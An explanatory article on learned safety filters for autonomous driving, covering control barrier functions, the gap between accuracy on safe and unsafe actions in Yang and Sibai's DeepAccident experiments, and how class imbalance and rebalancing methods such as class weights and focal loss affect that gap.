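# Unequal accuracy on safe and unsafe actions in learned driving safety filters

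## What a learned safety filter decides and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety filter sits between a driving policy and the vehicle. Many times a second, the policy proposes an action, such as a steering angle and a braking force. The filter checks the proposal against the current situation and either lets it through or changes it. The vehicle executes the result, and the loop repeats from the new situation. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that monitors the system continuously and intervenes only where a proposed action would compromise safety later on. The proposals can come from almost any source. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) mentions neural networks, controllers hand-designed by experts, and human operators. Oh and colleagues tested their filter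 with 83 people driving in a racing simulator.

Because the filter handles only safety, engineers can design the policy for speed or comfort and replace it without rebuilding the filter. But nothing in this loop checks the filter, so the car carries out any unsafe action the filter accepts.

### Unsafe states and unsafe actions

A survey by Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, gives the example of a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 6 metres per second, it needs 6²/(2 × 5) = 3.6 metres to stop. Contact with the obstacle is an unsafe state, but so is being 3 metres away at that speed, because no braking can prevent the collision. Hess and colleagues call such states potential collision states and count as safe only those from which the car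 can still avoid harm.

If the car is instead exactly 3.6 metres from the obstacle, the state is still barely safe, because full braking stops the car at the obstacle. Coasting is an unsafe action in that state. A filter exists to catch such actions, and one that detected only unsafe states would raise the alarm only once no action could prevent a collision. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, include this distinction in their training data. In each simulated accident, they label the five frames before the collision, about half a second, as safe states with unsafe actions.

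### The barrier function and its inequality

A control barrier function puts this picture into a formula. It is a function B of the state x that meets two sign conditions and one condition on actions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every safe state.
- B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- In every state, at least one available action u satisfies Ḃ(x, u) + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here Ḃ(x, u) is the rate at which B changes when the vehicle takes action u in state x, and γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The third condition limits how fast B may fall. B may drop quickly far inside the safe region, where it is large, but not at all on the boundary, where it is zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the central theorem that, under mild smoothness conditions, a system that starts in the safe region stays there if its controller always picks actions that satisfy the inequality.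 If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, satisfying the same inequality drives it back.

For the braking car, Hess and colleagues define B as the distance left minus the distance needed to stop, and set γ(B) = 2B. When the car is 8 metres from the obstacle and moving at 6 metres per second, B is 8 − 3.6 = 4.4. Coasting lowers B by 6 per second, and the inequality allows up to 8.8, so coasting is acceptable. It remains acceptable until the car is 6.6 metres from the obstacle, where B is 3 and the limit is exactly 6.

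Beyond that point the filter needs a replacement action, and the usual choice is the acceptable action nearest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to Ḃ(x, u) + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0.

When the action enters the vehicle's dynamics linearly, as in ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the constraint is linear in u. Finding the acceptable action nearest to the proposal is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough for real-time control. If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. For a car travelling at 6 metres per second, 5 metres from the obstacle, the constraint requires braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared or harder, so the filter replaces coasting with braking at 2.7. At 3.6 metres from the obstacle, the required braking rises to the full 5 metres per second squared.

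The same inequality can also classify actions without any optimisation. The filter accepts a proposed action if the left-hand side is zero or more, and refuses it otherwise. Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, classify recorded driving actions this way, which lets them evaluate a filter on a dataset without putting it in control of a vehicle. Lavanakul and colleagues treat the constraint as a boundary that divides the space of possible actions. Their filters learn that boundary directly, and a barrier function is a special case of how to define it.

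An action the filter rejects is not always dangerous, though. Lavanakul and colleagues distinguish certified actions from uncertified ones, which *could* lead to a violation. In the braking example, the filter rejects coasting when the car is 5 metres from the obstacle, although the car could coast another 1.4 metres and still stop in time. With γ(B) = 10B instead of 2B, the filter would allow coasting until the car was 4.2 metres from the obstacle. So even when the physics is known exactly, the designer's choice of γ partly determines the balance between allowing and rejecting actions.

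### Why engineers learn the filter, and what they give up

Nobody can write B down by hand for a car with six cameras in city traffic. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* that the classical methods need a model of the dynamics and a formal description of the failures to avoid, and that they do not scale beyond a few dimensions. A camera image provides neither and has far too many dimensions. The alternative is to start from a backbone, a vision network already trained on a large collection of images. The backbone compresses the camera frames into a latent, a vector of numbers with no readable meaning, and a smaller network learns the barrier function or the dividing line from that latent. How the latent changes when the car brakes is also unknown. Of the three training methods that Yang and Sibai compare, two learn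 an approximate model of that change and the third uses no such model.

A hand-derived filter can fail when it assumes simpler dynamics than the vehicle really has. In the experiments of *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), such a filter left between 29 and 35% of episodes unsafe. Learning can reduce the equipment a filter needs. The filter in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), which protects a robot moving among people, runs on colour images alone, without localisation or an estimate of where the obstacles are.

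A learned filter loses the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem requires a function that meets its conditions in every state, and training enforces them imperfectly on a finite set of examples. Yang and Sibai state that none of the methods they test guarantees a valid barrier. Verifying the trained network would restore the guarantee in principle, but Tabbara and Sibai point out that verification algorithms, like the classical design methods, scale poorly with the number of dimensions. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, treat errors as inevitable and expect more of them where training data are sparse. Their method adjusts the filter during operation and bounds its long-run error rate, which they call a soft guarantee rather than a hard one.

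Compression adds a problem that more training of the small network does not fix. Two different physical situations can produce the same latent, and the filter must then treat them alike. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which the latent always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe, and proves that no monitor working from the latent and the control inputs can detect this. The system is a mathematical construction and doesn't show how often this happens on a road. Hess and colleagues stress that even the hand-derived filter's guarantee depends on accurate models, accurate measurements and a correct list of what counts as harm. But a learned filter that works from camera images has no such guarantee, so trust in it has to be based on how often it is right.

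### Four outcomes

Each proposed action is truly safe or truly unsafe, and the filter accepts or refuses it.

| | Filter accepts | Filter refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is safe** | Correct acceptance | False refusal |
| **Action is unsafe** | Miss | Correct refusal |

Safe accuracy is the share of truly safe actions that the filter accepts, and the false refusal rate is one minus that share. Unsafe accuracy is the share of truly unsafe actions that the filter refuses, and the miss rate is one minus that share. The two accuracies come from different rows of the table, so a filter can score high on one and low on the other. In a test on recorded data, "truly" means "according to the label", so a wrong label makes a correct decision count as an error.

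The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are unsafe where the filter is used. It links the two accuracies to the single figure that people usually mean by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct:

overall accuracy = base rate × unsafe accuracy + (1 − base rate) × safe accuracy.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives this identity in general form. When unsafe actions are rare, the first term is close to zero, so overall accuracy nearly equals safe accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of safe and unsafe accuracy, so it weights both equally whatever the base rate.

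Suppose three filters each judge the same 1,000 proposed actions, of which 990 are safe and 10 are unsafe. The first filter accepts every action, and the second refuses every action. The third refuses 8 of the 10 unsafe actions but also wrongly refuses 99 of the 990 safe ones. Its error rates come from a worked example in Baygin and colleagues, applied here to a set in which 1% of actions are unsafe.

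| Filter | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 99% | 50% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| Refuses 8 unsafe and 99 safe actions | 90% | 80% | 89.9% | 85% |

The filter that accepts everything is 99% accurate but stops no unsafe actions. The filter that refuses everything has perfect unsafe accuracy, but the car cannot drive. The third filter is the only useful one, yet its overall accuracy is nine points lower than that of the filter that accepts everything. Balanced accuracy ranks the useful filter first and gives the other two 50%, the same as random guessing. Even so, 99 of the useful filter's 107 refusals interrupt safe driving. If one in ten actions were unsafe and the filter's accuracies on safe and unsafe actions stayed the same, 80 of every 170 refusals would be justified.

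### Thresholds and the trade-off curve

A filter gives each action a score, such as the left-hand side of the barrier inequality with its sign reversed, so that a higher score means a riskier action. The threshold is the score at which the filter switches from accepting to refusing. The inequality sets it at zero, but an engineer can move it, and when the barrier function is learned, there is no particular reason to expect zero to be the right threshold.

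Lowering the threshold makes the filter refuse more actions of both kinds, so unsafe accuracy rises or stays the same, while safe accuracy falls or stays the same. Each threshold gives the filter one operating point, a pair of safe and unsafe accuracies. Sweeping the threshold across its full range traces out the trade-off curve, or ROC curve. Every filter's curve has the same two ends, accepting everything and refusing everything. A better filter has a curve that comes closer to perfect accuracy on both classes between those ends.

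The AUC, the area under this curve, is the chance that the filter scores a random unsafe action as riskier than a random safe one, with ties counting half. The 1,000 actions above form 990 × 10 = 9,900 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 means that the filter ranks the equivalent of 7,920 of them correctly. Random guessing gives 0.50. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image-analysis systems, lists this direct interpretation and independence of the base rate among the AUC's strengths. Yang and Sibai report the AUC because a trivial filter can have perfect accuracy on either class alone.

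The AUC measures how well a filter's scores could separate unsafe actions from safe ones, regardless of the threshold the filter uses. A filter could score every unsafe action above every safe one, for a perfect AUC of 1, and still stop nothing because its threshold is higher than every score. The operating point measures how the filter performs at its chosen threshold.

### Three explanations of the gap

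Learned driving filters often recognise safe actions far more reliably than unsafe ones, and some attempts to correct this produce filters that reject most safe actions. One possible explanation is that the filter sees too few unsafe actions to learn to recognise them. Qu, Huang and colleagues note in *SAFER* (2026) that logs of competent driving rarely contain failures. A second is that training weighs the two errors badly or the threshold is in the wrong place, so a filter that ranks actions adequately still strikes a poor balance between the errors. A third is that the labels or inputs do not separate the two classes, because near-identical moments carry opposite labels or the latent representation lacks the information needed to distinguish them.

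## The gap measured on simulated accidents

In October 2024 Yang and Sibai trained filters with three existing methods on the same simulated accidents and published each method's accuracy on safe actions and on unsafe actions. Two of the methods produced filters that accept most unsafe actions, and the third produced filters that refuse many safe ones.

### The accidents

The data come from *DeepAccident* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a collection built with the driving simulator CARLA. It recreates types of crash from the pre-crash reports of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The 12 scenarios all take place at intersections and include running a red light and turning left across oncoming traffic. For each run, the designers chose two vehicles whose planned paths cross and shifted their starting positions so that both would reach the crossing point at about the same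 time. The vehicles still react to traffic by simple rules, so they collide at varied angles, and some runs end in unplanned crashes, for instance with a pedestrian. Other runs contain no collision.

A run ends at a collision, at the end of the route or after ten seconds. The whole dataset has 691 scenarios and 57,000 frames, recorded ten times a second, with six cameras around each vehicle. Wang and colleagues intended it for predicting accidents. It doesn't give the time of each collision, so Yang and Sibai found the first frame of each one by hand and derived their labels from it. They label every action from half a second before impact onward as unsafe.

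### From six images to one state

Each filter uses a frozen backbone, which training doesn't change, to turn each of the six camera images into a vector. An attention layer learns how much weight to give each camera and combines the six vectors into a weighted sum. Images from a single moment don't show how fast anything is moving, so a small network combines this sum with the previous state and action to produce the state x that the filter uses. The action u is the vehicle's two-dimensional velocity.

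Yang and Sibai compared four pretrained backbones. ViT and ResNet were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CLIP on internet images and their accompanying text, and VC-1 on robotics data that included navigation. As a baseline, they trained filters on the exact position and velocity of every road user instead of images. They trained every combination of method and input five times, each with a different random seed.

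### Three ways to learn the filter

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, designed the first method, iDBF, for cases in which engineers have recordings of safe behaviour and none of failures. It works in three steps:

1. A network learns approximate dynamics, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, by predicting how the latent state changes after each action.
2. A second network learns which actions the demonstrators tend to take. The method picks actions that this network rates as unlikely, runs them through the learned dynamics for one time step and treats the resulting states as unsafe.
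3. A third network learns the barrier function B from the safe and unsafe states.

The loss for the third step has three parts. Writing [z]₊ for the larger of z and zero, and ε for a small positive margin that can differ between the parts, it is

w₁ · mean [ε − B(x_safe)]₊ + w₂ · mean [ε + B(x_unsafe)]₊ + w₃ · mean [ε − Ḃ(x_safe, u_safe) − γ(B(x_safe))]₊.

The first part penalises a barrier value that is too low in a safe state, and the second penalises a value that is too high in an unsafe state. The third applies a penalty when the barrier inequality excludes a safe action. Castañeda and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car in a corridor with four right-angled turns, where it filtered the commands of a controller that only drives straight ahead. The filter cut the share of time the car was in contact with a wall from 81% to 1.56%. Yang and Sibai already had collisions in their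 data, so they left out the second step and used their labelled states.

The second method, SABLAS, also learns dynamics and a barrier, but it corrects for errors in the dynamics. The original version (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) trains the barrier together with a controller. The dynamics model predicts the next state, and the method adds the difference between the true next state and the prediction, which makes the corrected value exact. Training treats this difference as a constant, so the controller still learns through the model, which has gradients, unlike the real system. The improved controller then runs in the simulator to produce new data, and the cycle repeats for up to 2,000 rounds. In simulations of a drone among 1,024 other drones and a ship among 32 other ships, this brought the safety rate close to 100%.

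Yang and Sibai could not repeat the cycle because, as far as they knew, the code that generated DeepAccident was not public. They ran only the first round, on the recorded data, and trained only the barrier. Their SABLAS results are therefore for a reduced version of the method. Its loss has the same three parts as iDBF's, but uses the change in B over one time step instead of Ḃ.

Neither loss, as Yang and Sibai print it, penalizes accepting an unsafe action. The third part covers only safe actions. A barrier filter can learn to refuse an unsafe action only indirectly, if the learned dynamics predict that the action will lower B too quickly.

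Discriminating hyperplanes (DH), the method of Lavanakul and colleagues, needs neither dynamics nor a barrier. A network takes the state x and outputs a vector a(x) and a number b(x), and the filter accepts the action u if a(x)·u ≥ b(x). If u is a velocity with two components, the boundary between accepted and rejected actions is a straight line that moves as the scene changes. With a = (−1, 0) and b = −8, for example, the filter accepts any velocity whose forward component is at most 8 metres per second. The loss has one penalty for safe actions on the wrong side of the line, or too close to it, and another for unsafe actions. Unlike the two barrier losses, it directly penalises accepted unsafe actions.

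In the original supervised version, Lavanakul and colleagues try many actions in each state and label each one by whether it keeps the system within a known safe set. DeepAccident contains only the action the vehicle took, so the network has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe actions in each scene from one labelled action and whatever it can carry over from similar scenes.

### The measured accuracies

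The table gives Yang and Sibai's results for actions. Accuracies are in per cent, and the figure after each ± is the spread over the five seeds.

| Method | Input | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDBF | ViT | 97.24 ± 0.67 | 23.04 ± 5.01 | 0.79 |
| iDBF | ResNet | 96.18 ± 1.30 | 19.73 ± 4.61 | 0.71 |
| iDBF | CLIP | 94.06 ± 3.09 | 38.53 ± 8.71 | 0.79 |
| iDBF | VC-1 | 92.36 ± 3.13 | 44.51 ± 10.18 | 0.83 |
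| iDBF | Exact positions | 91.65 ± 1.33 | 49.62 ± 3.05 | 0.77 |
| SABLAS | ViT | 97.40 ± 0.61 | 17.88 ± 3.18 | 0.52 |
| SABLAS | ResNet | 93.38 ± 1.15 | 20.16 ± 1.20 | 0.52 |
| SABLAS | CLIP | 90.66 ± 4.36 | 45.87 ± 10.11 | 0.66 |
| SABLAS | VC-1 | 86.73 ± 4.25 | 53.64 ± 9.04 | 0.70 |
| SABLAS | Exact positions | 80.70 ± 2.18 | 53.32 ± 1.67 | 0.68 |
| DH | ViT | 59.84 ± 22.86 | 70.76 ± 14.49 | 0.68 |
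| DH | ResNet | 56.38 ± 10.35 | 70.82 ± 12.79 | 0.70 |
| DH | CLIP | 34.95 ± 7.76 | 82.72 ± 8.85 | 0.65 |
| DH | VC-1 | 26.84 ± 15.39 | 91.79 ± 5.47 | 0.69 |

With the VC-1 backbone, iDBF correctly classifies 92.36% of safe actions and 44.51% of unsafe ones, compared with 86.73% and 53.64% for SABLAS and 26.84% and 91.79% for DH. The iDBF filter therefore accepts about 55 of every 100 unsafe actions and refuses about 8 of every 100 safe ones, while the DH filter accepts about 8 unsafe actions and refuses about 73 safe ones.

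Unsafe accuracy is lower than safe accuracy for both barrier methods, whatever the input, and higher for DH with every backbone. Changing the training method was enough to reverse the asymmetry, even though the accidents, labels and backbones stayed the same.

All the barrier methods are much more accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones. Their lowest safe accuracy is 80.70%, while their highest unsafe accuracy is 53.64%. The gap is widest for iDBF with the ViT backbone, which has 97.24% safe accuracy and 23.04% unsafe accuracy, so it accepts more than three quarters of the unsafe actions. Better images alone would not close the gap, since iDBF still accepts half of the unsafe actions when it receives the exact position and velocity of every road user.

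The barrier methods recognise unsafe states somewhat better than unsafe actions. With VC-1, iDBF recognises 60.61% of unsafe states and 44.51% of unsafe actions. The figure for actions may overstate how well the filter works before impact, because it includes actions taken after impact, when the state is already unsafe. If the filter refuses these later actions about as often as it recognises unsafe states, it must refuse fewer than 44.51% of the actions just before impact, which matter most.

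With VC-1, DH has high unsafe accuracy even though it ranks actions less well than iDBF, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.83. Replacing iDBF with DH raises unsafe accuracy by 47 points and lowers safe accuracy by 66, so balanced accuracy falls from 68.4% to 59.3%. In their summary of findings, Yang and Sibai write that DH outperforms the other methods at detecting unsafe actions, and only later that it performs poorly on safe ones.

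They attribute the barrier methods' weakness to errors in the dynamics, which were learned from few accidents even though training repeated the accident sequences ten times.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The reversed gap in DH is well supported for CLIP and VC-1 but only suggested for ViT and ResNet, given the spread across seeds. The gap is 48 points with CLIP and 65 with VC-1, several times the spread. With ViT it is only 11 points, and the safe accuracy used to calculate it varies by 23 points from seed to seed. With ResNet it is 14 points, and the spreads are 10 and 13 points.

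In a more extreme example from a second experiment, Yang and Sibai used ViT as the backbone and kept a separate state for each camera instead of fusing the six views. SABLAS then had a safe accuracy of 50.01 ± 49.99, an unsafe accuracy of 50.00 ± 50.00 and an AUC of 0.50. The paper calls the figure after ± a variance, but values like these make sense only as standard deviations. A mean of 50 with a spread of 50 arises when most seeds end near 0 or near 100, so some seeds probably produced a filter that accepted almost everything, and others one that refused almost everything. The method was the same for every seed, so the way the filter failed depended on the random starting point of training.

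The paper's main table also contains what looks like an error. Its row for DH with exact positions gives a safe accuracy of 91.65 ± 1.33, an unsafe accuracy of 49.62 ± 3.05 and an AUC of 76.87 ± 1.77. These figures, including the spreads, are identical to those for iDBF with exact positions, and the table above leaves the row out. The row conflicts with the paper's discussion, which gives 70.76% as DH's lowest unsafe accuracy and says that DH's highest safe accuracy is below the lowest of the other two methods. But another passage relies on the row when it says that exact positions give the best AUC with DH. Without reliable figures for this baseline, we can't tell from the experiment whether DH refuses so many safe actions because of the images or for some other reason.

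A smaller inconsistency affects DH with ViT. The second experiment includes the same fused setting as the main table, and its iDBF and SABLAS figures match exactly, but its DH figures are (63.58, 61.82) instead of (59.84, 70.76). This changes an 11-point gap in one direction into a 2-point gap in the other. Both results lie within the spread over seeds, so the reversal with this backbone may not be real.

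The choice of test data probably matters less. DeepAccident's test split lacks the vehicles' velocities, which are the actions the filters judge, so Yang and Sibai tested on the validation split and set aside a tenth of the training data for validation. Wang and colleagues found that their accident-prediction models scored about the same on the test and validation splits. But the validation split has only 104 scenarios, and frames from the same crash are very similar. The unsafe accuracies therefore come from about a hundred crash scenarios at most, and the spread over seeds does not include the uncertainty from so small a sample.

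The whole test was also offline, on recorded actions, so the results don't show how good the filter's replacement actions would be or what situations a car would reach after an intervention. Yang and Sibai plan an online test.

### Whether the pattern recurs in later work

The same laboratory later made use of the two kinds of failure. One of Tabbara and Sibai's ensembles combines a member that is accurate on safe actions with another that is accurate on unsafe ones. That work uses the same dataset and labels, so it is not independent evidence.

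In 2025 Tabbara and colleagues studied new tasks, including one in CARLA in which a car follows another and sometimes hits it. They plot accuracy separately for collision and non-collision states, but not for actions, and they did not use CARLA when they tested filters in control of a vehicle. The closest such test used a simulated car that must cross an arena with hazards to reach a goal. Without a filter, the car reached the goal in all 50 episodes and violated the safety rule for an average of 61 time steps per episode. With a filter on a frozen VC-1 backbone, it averaged 53 violations and reached the goal in 38% of episodes. Training the backbone along with the filter reduced violations to 19 and successes to 24%. This resembles the overcautious failure of DH, but false refusals may not be the only cause. This filter intervenes by handing control to a backup policy, which may itself be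 bad at reaching the goal.

Other studies of driving filters report collision counts. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a poorly trained driving policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios without the filter, and none with it. This is strong evidence that the filter stopped the dangerous actions in those runs, but it doesn't show how many safe actions the filter changed. The accompanying analysis counts a proposed action as unsafe whenever the filter altered it, so by definition it can't count any false refusals.

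Outside driving, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports both errors for a task with a moving ball. One of its filters divides the latent space into cells and makes one decision per cell. It refuses 42 to 44% of safe transitions and accepts 1.1 to 1.3% of hazards. Its accuracy is therefore about 57% on safe transitions and 99% on hazards, a gap in the same direction as in DH. This extends the evidence for a gap beyond DeepAccident, but the evidence that one training method reverses the gap on the same driving data still comes from Yang and Sibai's experiment.

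## First explanation: too few unsafe examples

Recorded driving contains very few unsafe actions. Even near-accidents usually end well, because the driver brakes or swerves in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias, because a model trained on such logs learns what follows a dangerous moment only from the moments that ended safely. DeepAccident has many crashes, but it too consists mostly of safe driving. Under Yang and Sibai's labels, a ten-second run that ends in a crash has about 95 frames of safe actions and 5 of unsafe ones.

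A ratio like this can cause an accuracy gap in two ways. First, a filter that makes as few errors as possible will favour the common class, even if it ranks actions well. Second, a filter trained on few unsafe actions may have learned a poor description of them. Repeating or reweighting examples can correct the bias towards the common class, but it can't add information that is missing from the examples.

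### How class proportions move the threshold

Suppose that a filter's risk scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for safe actions and mean 2 for unsafe ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that both kinds of error count equally, and that there are r safe actions for every unsafe one. At a score s, the curve for unsafe actions is e^(2s − 2) times as high as the curve for safe ones. Refusing an action with that score is therefore more often right than wrong when e^(2s − 2) is greater than r. Taking logarithms gives the threshold with the fewest errors:

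t = 1 + ½ ln r.

The table shows what this threshold does to the two accuracies.

| Safe to unsafe examples | Threshold | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 99 to 1 | 3.30 | 99.95% | 9.7% | 92.1% |
| 99 to 10 (each unsafe example repeated ten times) | 2.15 | 98.4% | 44.2% | 92.1% |

When safe actions outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, the filter minimizes its total errors by using a threshold of 3.30, where it misses nine out of ten unsafe actions. Among 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, this threshold gives 5 false refusals and 90 misses. Lowering it to 1 gives about 1,571 false refusals and 16 misses. Accepting every action gives 100 misses, only five more errors than the optimum.

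Repeating each unsafe example ten times lowers the threshold by ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, and recovers much of the lost accuracy on unsafe actions. The AUC stays the same because the scores don't change.

The iDBF results look much like the second and third rows. With the VC-1 backbone, iDBF has an AUC of 0.83, the same as two normal curves 1.35 standard deviations apart. On those curves, a threshold that accepts 92.4% of safe actions refuses 47% of unsafe ones, and Yang and Sibai measured 44.5%. For the other three backbones, the same calculation comes within six percentage points of the measured unsafe accuracy. A lower threshold on the VC-1 curves would give 75% accuracy on both classes. So a misplaced threshold could account for most of iDBF's gap, and class proportions are an obvious possible cause. The calculation is less accurate for SABLAS with VC-1, where it gives an unsafe accuracy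 of 35% and the measured figure is 54%.

### Too few examples to find the boundary

In the example above, the filter is given both exact score distributions. A real filter has to estimate them. A second example shows what happens when it has few unsafe actions to learn from.

Suppose that a latent consists of 500 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The centre of the unsafe latents lies 2 units from the centre of the safe ones. The filter averages the safe training latents, averages the unsafe ones, and refuses any new action whose latent is closer to the unsafe average. Class proportions play no part in this rule. Safe examples are plentiful, so the safe average is accurate. The approximate results depend on the number of distinct unsafe examples:

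| Distinct unsafe examples | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 65% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 43.4% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 79.5% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92% |

With 100 examples, the unsafe average is off by about 0.1 in each of the 500 directions. Together, these errors put it about 2.2 from the true unsafe centre, which is more than the distance between the true safe and unsafe centres. New unsafe actions don't share the accidental features of the 100 training examples, so most of them end up closer to the safe average.

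The strongest argument that rarity explains the gap is that a shortage of unsafe examples produces a large gap in the observed direction even when the filter gives both classes equal weight. The row for 100 examples is close to iDBF's result with VC-1 only by coincidence, because the numbers 500 and 100 are arbitrary.

The AUC separates the two effects. Changing the proportions moves the filter along its trade-off curve without changing the AUC, while a shortage of examples lowers the whole curve and therefore the AUC. Copying each of the 100 unsafe examples ten times would not change their average, so the second table would stay the same.

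### Ways to rebalance the training data

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which repeats unsafe examples. A variant called SMOTE creates new ones by picking a point on the line between an unsafe example and one of its nearest unsafe neighbours. Undersampling discards safe examples until the classes are closer in number, but it loses any useful information in the discarded examples. Class weights leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss on each unsafe example by a constant. With 99 safe examples per unsafe one, a weight of 99 gives the two classes the same total weight in the loss.

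Focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples instead of common ones. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p.

With γ = 0, focal loss is the ordinary log loss. If a model classifies 99 safe actions correctly with probability 0.99 each, and gives one unsafe action only a 0.1 chance of being unsafe, the safe actions together contribute about 1.0 to the ordinary loss and the unsafe one contributes 2.3. With γ = 2 the contributions are about 0.0001 and 1.9, so training concentrates almost entirely on the unsafe action. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) used γ = 2 to train a planner on more than 500 hours of driving in Las Vegas, where 90% of the scenarios were straight driving. The learned model scores possible trajectories, and a separate hand-built filter removes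 the unsafe ones, so the work doesn't test focal loss on a learned filter.

A filter that trains alongside a driving policy can also forget earlier failures. As the policy improves, it fails less often, so new data contain fewer unsafe examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) store safe and unsafe examples in separate replay buffers. They train their safety critic, a network that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over the next steps, on batches drawn 20% from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one. In the two-curve example, this one-to-four ratio of safe to unsafe examples would lower the threshold to 0.31 and give 62% accuracy on safe actions and 95% on unsafe ones.

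The imbalance is smaller in the robot results. Ju and colleagues report that on flat ground the critic classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe and 7.4% of safe episodes as unsafe. On uneven ground, which was not part of its training, the figures were 17.6% and 6.1%. An earlier fall predictor, SafeFall, missed more unsafe episodes (16.8% on flat ground and 24.8% on uneven ground) but raised fewer false alarms (1.6% and 1.3%). However, the critic's error rates conflict with its overall accuracy in the same table, which is 61.6% on flat ground. Overall accuracy must lie between the accuracies on the two classes, here 92.0% and 92.6%, so at least one of these numbers doesn't measure what the paper says it does. The critic also differs from SafeFall in its labels and in combining five networks, and the paper's ablation varies how far ahead the critic predicts, so the effect of the two buffers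 alone is unknown.

As a side effect, rebalancing inflates the predicted probability that an action is unsafe. Repeating every unsafe example ten times multiplies the odds that an example is unsafe by ten, and a network that fits the repeated data well will learn the inflated odds. In the two-curve example, an action that scores 2.15 then has a predicted 50% chance of being unsafe, while its true chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. An engineer who needs true probabilities must divide the predicted odds by ten. An engineer could also get an identical filter without oversampling, either by refusing every action with a true risk above 9% or by penalizing a miss ten times as heavily as a false refusal.

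### When class weights work

Bibb, Rivas and Tayba (2025), in *Predicting Traffic Accident Severity with Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on about 330,000 accidents in Texas to predict severity on a four-level scale from conditions known beforehand, such as location and road layout. The classes were very uneven, with level two making up 71.0% of the records and level one only 0.3%. They weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, which gave each level-one example a weight of 75.94 and each level-two example a weight of 0.35.

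They then removed the weights and kept everything else the same. Overall accuracy rose from 66.7% to 76.2%, and accuracy on level two rose from 65.6% to 92.1%. But the average error rate across the four classes rose from 0.36 to 0.67, and none of the network's 329,284 predictions was level one, the rarest class. Overall accuracy therefore favours a network that never predicts the rarest class, just as it favours a filter that accepts every action.

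Class weights don't always have so much influence. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights changed the share of images that the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect disappeared after enough training. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

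This happens because a large network can usually classify every training example correctly, and it then keeps lowering the loss by making its outputs more extreme. For a correct answer with margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight of 256 gives e^(−(m − 5.5)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 5.5. As margins grow without limit, this fixed reduction matters less and less. The final boundary therefore depends on where the examples closest to it lie, not on their weights.

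Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored part of the weights' effect. This fits the explanation, because the penalty stops the outputs from growing. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also restored some of the effect, though they could not establish why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Undersampling, which removes examples of one class, did change the networks' predictions, and weights failed to undo the change. Undersampling is therefore a possible alternative to weights where data are plentiful, but unsafe driving data are scarce.

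*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later showed when the effect fades. It proved that when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent approaches the same boundary whatever the importance weights, which change only how quickly it gets there. When the classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable and the weights shift the final boundary. Convergence is slow even in the separable case. The bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. A network that stops training early can therefore still show a strong effect of the importance weights.

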